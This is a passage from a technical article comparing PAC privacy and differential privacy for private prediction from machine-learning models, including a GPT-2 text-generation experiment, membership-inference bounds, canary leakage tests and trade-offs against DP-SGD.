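where b is the budget for one answer. After T answers, the total is at most bT. If p is the attacker's chance of correctly guessing whether a particular record was used, then

p · ln(2p) + (1 − p) · ln(2(1 − p)) ≤ bT

With b = 2⁻³², about one in four billion, p is at most 51.08% after a million answers. Adding up the budgets is valid only because the server keeps updating the probability of each subset, as an attacker would, and adjusts the noise to match.

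| Dataset | Model trained on all data | Half the data, no noise | Half the data, b = 2⁻³² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 87.4% | 87.2% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.4% | 95.8% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.0% | 77.8% | 56.1% |
| Film reviews | 87.1% | 85.1% | 69.1% |

The accuracy depends on how often the models agree. At this budget, if 127 models chose one label and one chose another, the noise would be about 4,000 times larger than the difference between the two answers. The server would pick one of the two labels almost at random, whereas the noise in the PATE example is very unlikely to change the result of a 200 to 50 vote. Once the choice is random, a tighter budget has little effect on accuracy, which falls by only 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 between b = 2⁻¹⁶ and b = 2⁻³². When Zhu and colleagues tested differentially private voting with a fixed limit on membership inference, the accuracy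 of the voting fell to the level of random guessing as the number of answers grew.

### A million tokens from GPT-2

In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) extended the method to text. Their pool had 2,048 Wikipedia articles and 16 canaries, arranged into 128 overlapping subsets. For each subset, they fine-tuned a small set of weights added to GPT-2-small, which has 124 million weights of its own. At each step, the candidates were the public GPT-2's 200 most probable tokens, and each of the 128 models voted for one. The server added noise to the real model's vote and output the winning token. Running all 128 models together took five times as long as running one.

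The models agreed unanimously on 83% of tokens. The public model predicted the next token correctly 38.2% of the time, and a model fine-tuned on all the articles did so 43.9% of the time. With b = 2⁻³², the protected system reached 42.4% and so achieved 74% of the gain from fine-tuning. With this b, an attacker's success at membership inference is at most 51.08% after a million tokens. Most of the accuracy lost relative to the fine-tuned model came from training on half the data.

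Choosing at random did little harm here because the models were rarely right when they disagreed. In 70% of those cases, no model voted for the correct token. In the rest, the most popular token was correct only 52% of the time, so choosing it would have been little better than picking at random.

In a separate comparison, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani set both their system and PMixED to limit the success of membership inference to 73%, equivalent to an ε of about 1. The table shows how much of each system's own improvement over the public model remained after adding privacy. PMixED has two figures because the researchers converted its privacy budget in two ways, one more generous than the official software's.

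| Tokens | PAC privacy | PMixED, generous budget | PMixED, standard budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 56% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 19% | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 98% | 3% | 1% |

The 98% is higher than the earlier 74% because it excludes the loss from training on half the data. PMixED declines as the number of tokens grows because it has to divide a fixed budget among them. At a million tokens, even with the generous budget, the public model alone produced 85% of them. The small collection of articles also put PMixED at a disadvantage, since it allowed at most 32 separate groups instead of the original 80. PMixED also has to satisfy differential privacy, a stronger guarantee, so matching the two systems on membership inference doesn't make their protection equal.

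### What the weaker guarantee allows

Under PAC privacy, the limit of 51.08% holds only if the server chose the subset at random and the attacker has no other evidence about that choice. If a hospital used every patient's record, or an attacker could find out which half it used, the guarantee would not hide that a patient was included. Xiao and Devadas show that differential privacy implies PAC privacy under some assumptions about what the attacker already knows, but PAC privacy does not in general imply differential privacy.

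Mutual information is also an average, so the total budget for a million answers, about 0.00023, would permit a system that revealed the real subset once in every 21,000 runs and nothing otherwise. The Gaussian noise used here doesn't fail in this way, but only differential privacy with a negligible δ would rule out such a system. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) notes that mechanisms based on a mutual information budget don't provide this worst-case protection without further constraints.

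Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani's canary test shows another gap, because noise hid whether the real model had trained on a canary but didn't stop the system from revealing the canary's secret token. GPT-2 didn't memorise the canaries on its own, so they forced memorisation by making the 64 models whose subsets contained a canary vote for its secret token. Without noise, the system output the token when the real subset contained the canary and almost never otherwise. With b = 2⁻¹⁶, it output the token 49% to 51% of the time when the real subset contained the canary and about 51% of the time when it didn't.

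Both results follow from the 64-to-64 vote. The noise makes the server pick almost at random between the secret token and the alternative, whichever subset it chose, so seeing the token doesn't reveal which subset that was. The guarantee protects only the choice of subset and assumes the attacker already knows the pool's contents.

Differential privacy would compare this system with one whose pool never contained the canary. Without the canary, no model would vote for the secret token, so the token's probability would fall from about one half to zero. No finite ε allows that drop unless δ is also about one half. In PATE, by contrast, only one teacher would train on the canary, so the canary could change only one vote.

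Suppose one record in the pool contained Anna Berg's phone number, and the 64 models trained on that record had memorised the number. If the other 64 models always agreed on a single alternative, the server would output a ten-token number in full about once in a thousand attempts, compared with one in ten billion for a random guess. If ten records contained the number, every subset would probably include at least one of them. All 128 models could then agree on the number, and the server would output it without any noise.

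### Hosted and published models

None of these methods protects an ordinary model whose weights are public, because anyone can run it without the noise. The developer has to build in the protection before release, either by training with DP-SGD or by training a student model only on protected answers. Zhu and colleagues trained such a student for CIFAR-10 on public images, using 210,000 answers from their system. The student reached 91.9% accuracy and limits membership inference to 50.49%, but that limit is still a PAC guarantee. DP-SGD with access to similar public images has reached 94.7% accuracy at ε = 1. Zhu and colleagues say their prediction service does not replace DP-SGD, because it neither releases a model nor answers unlimited questions.

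For a hosted model, differentially private voting suits a limited number of answers, such as labels for training a student model. PAC privacy can support many more answers if the main secret is whose records the developer used. A chatbot trained on patients' notes would also need protection against repeating what the notes say. *DP-UTIL* (Jarin and Eshete, 2021) compared up to five places to add noise and found that adding it to predictions reduced accuracy the least but left models more open to membership inference.

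Private prediction also stops protecting the records if someone steals the teachers or the 128 overlapping models. DP-SGD is therefore the safer choice for a hosted model if its weights might leak or the developer might later publish them.
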